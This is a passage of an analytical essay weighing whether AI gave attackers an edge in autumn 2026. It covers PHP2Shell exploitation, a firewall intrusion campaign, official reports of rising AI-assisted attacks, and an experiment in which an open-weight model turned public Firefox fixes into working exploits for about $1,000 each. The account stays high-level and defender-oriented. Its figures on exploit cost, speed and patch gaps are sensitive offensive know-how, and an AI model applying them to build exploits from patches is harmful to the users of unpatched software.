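Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before the patches came out, so the flaws were zero-days when the attacks began. But GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) notes that the PHP project had reserved identification numbers for them on October 12, so defenders already knew of them by then. Attackers may have found the same flaws independently or heard about them.

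A rough idea of an unpublished flaw may now be enough for an attacker to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who found such a flaw with his own AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately among several teams while they prepare a patch. If a rumor from those discussions lets an attacker find the flaw in hours, the defenders' search has led to the attacker's zero-day.

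After the patches were released, the number of attempted attacks rose sharply, but the number of known successes did not. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded 209,276 attempts between October 21 and 28. It confirmed only two successes on its deliberately vulnerable servers, both by the same attacker on the last day. An SC Media UK headline from about the same time, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, was fairly accurate. Attempts take so little effort with AI that their number is a poor measure of harm.

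A careful attacker did better. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an operation that the security company Dream uncovered and tentatively linked to China. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages anyone on the internet could reach, narrowed it to 240 in four countries, and took full control of 25. Three of the 25 were in a network affiliated with the US government.

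The attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Dream found a private exploit tailored to one make of firewall, an AI coding tool on the attacker's server, an AI attack platform set up to use Chinese models, and nearly 40 scripts in the same tidy style. This evidence suggests that AI helped the attacker build and run the operation, but it doesn't show that the attacker used AI to discover either flaw.

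Dream observed the attack four days after the PHP patches came out. Most owners of the firewalls probably could not have patched by then, because they have to wait for the manufacturer to update PHP.

Attackers also used PHP2Shell to get password data and the secrets behind two-factor logins from a European government body, and there were signs that AI agents took part, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Hackers used a different flaw, in the code-hosting software GitLab, to attack the server of Alpine Linux, a widely used version of Linux. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, gives this flaw the highest possible severity. There is no public evidence that the attackers found it with AI.

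### New flaws, old flaws and stolen passwords

Official reports from the autumn describe a broader increase. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

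Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, it would have received about 1,600 in the full month, at least eight times the spring level of fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. PHP2Shell cannot explain them, because its first known use was on October 17, the day after this count ended. A single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others may produce hundreds of reports.

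On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Such a warning doesn't provide an attack rate to compare with earlier years.

The fuzzing comparison concerns tools that find flaws, so only an attack through a newly found flaw shows that attackers are benefiting from the search for flaws. If a criminal uses an AI agent to try stolen passwords on a thousand login pages, AI makes the attack easier, but even a program with no flaws would be exposed to it. If the criminal uses a flaw from 2024, the cause is slow installation of the fix.

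| Evidence | How attackers got in, or planned to | Did attackers find a new flaw with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals' exploit, May | New flaw and stolen passwords | Very probably |
| Google's count to August | Mostly recent flaws, many already patched | Unknown, but no flood of zero-days |
| PHP2Shell before October 21 | New flaws that defenders also knew about | Unknown |
| The 25 firewalls | PHP2Shell after its patch, plus a Linux flaw from May | No sign of it |
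| UK report | Familiar methods, run faster and more cheaply | Rarely, if at all |
| Japanese reports and FBI warning | Not broken down in public | Unknown |

Only the exploit from May clearly fits the comparison with fuzzing, and it may never have harmed anyone. Most of the autumn's increase seems to come from automation and from attackers more quickly exploiting flaws that defenders had already published.

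The timing still fits a delayed advantage for attackers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it performs about as well on security tasks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The UK center says the rise in attacks began in September. If cheap open models caused much of it, defenders had roughly half a year's head start, which was plenty of time for Mozilla but not for a volunteer project with hundreds of unfixed reports.

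Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued by contrast a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had been open from the start. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little had changed more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by this but admits to being nervous. He points out that an attacker who finds an exploit must still get victims to encounter it. He now expects an expensive, turbulent adjustment in how people maintain software. A month or so was a short test, because criminals need time to build new tools around a model.

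### How repairs help attackers

AI has also made it cheap for attackers to turn defenders' patches into exploits, and to do so again with each new release.

On October 30, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), who work with the research organization Epoch AI, published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that had not yet reached users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page.

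Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The experiments leading up to the attacks cost more than $100,000, which brings the total to about $18,000 per attack if spread across all six. A criminal group might spend less by copying a working setup, or more if it lacked the researchers' skills. Either way, the cost is far below the millions of dollars that brokers offered for a browser exploit in 2024. Those exploits were worth more because they could stay secret for years, while an exploit built from a public fix loses most of its value when the next update arrives.

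The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent about $100,000 more trying to break into Chrome, without success. They make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

Other programs are exposed too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

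This problem grows as defenders fix more flaws. At Mozilla's 2025 rate of fixes, with a new version every four weeks, about 10 fixes were waiting for release at any moment. If Mozilla fixed about 334 flaws in October 2026, with releases two weeks apart, about 80 were waiting. Weekly updates would cut that to about 40. Mozilla has shortened the wait, but the number of fixes has risen more. Not every waiting fix is visible or exploitable, so these figures show only the direction of the change.

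The effect should fade as defenders work through the stock of old flaws. In the earlier illustration, defenders remove 10 flaws a month before they have the tool. In their first month with it, they remove 100, which gives attackers ten times as many patches to study. The number then falls to 55, then to about 33, and eventually back to 10. If developers also test code before release, it eventually falls to 2. The repairs therefore give attackers an extra temporary advantage, even if they never search for new flaws. This advantage lasts longer if each new model uncovers another batch of old flaws.

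Defenders can reduce this advantage by keeping fixes private until an update is ready and then delivering it quickly. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends patching within three days when attackers are already using a flaw that is severe or exposed to the internet. That deadline is hard for a hospital or a factory to meet, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

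### Which signs of an advantage are visible

Attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws that defenders already know about, as the growth in Google's count, the attacks on PHP2Shell and the Firefox experiment all indicate. They were probably also reaching more victims by autumn, judging by the UK report and the Japanese figures, although ordinary automation may account for much of that increase.

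There is no sign of the large spike in new flaws expected in the earlier illustration when only attackers have a tool. Google counted about 7.5 zero-days a month used by attackers in 2025. A tenfold increase would have produced 600 between January and August 2026, but Google counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities of every kind. Attackers could be saving some flaws for later, and investigators miss others, but more than three-quarters would have to have gone unseen for a tenfold increase to have happened, whereas investigators could much more easily miss a doubling.

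That result mostly covers months when defenders had the best models and most attackers did not. A more informative period began in August, when attackers could download a model good enough to build browser exploits and run it where no company could monitor them. Nobody yet has a reliable count of the zero-days attackers used in those months, or of how many they found with AI. Nobody knows how many of those flaws defenders had already found by then, either, which would show whether attackers were finding their own flaws or relying on defenders' discoveries.
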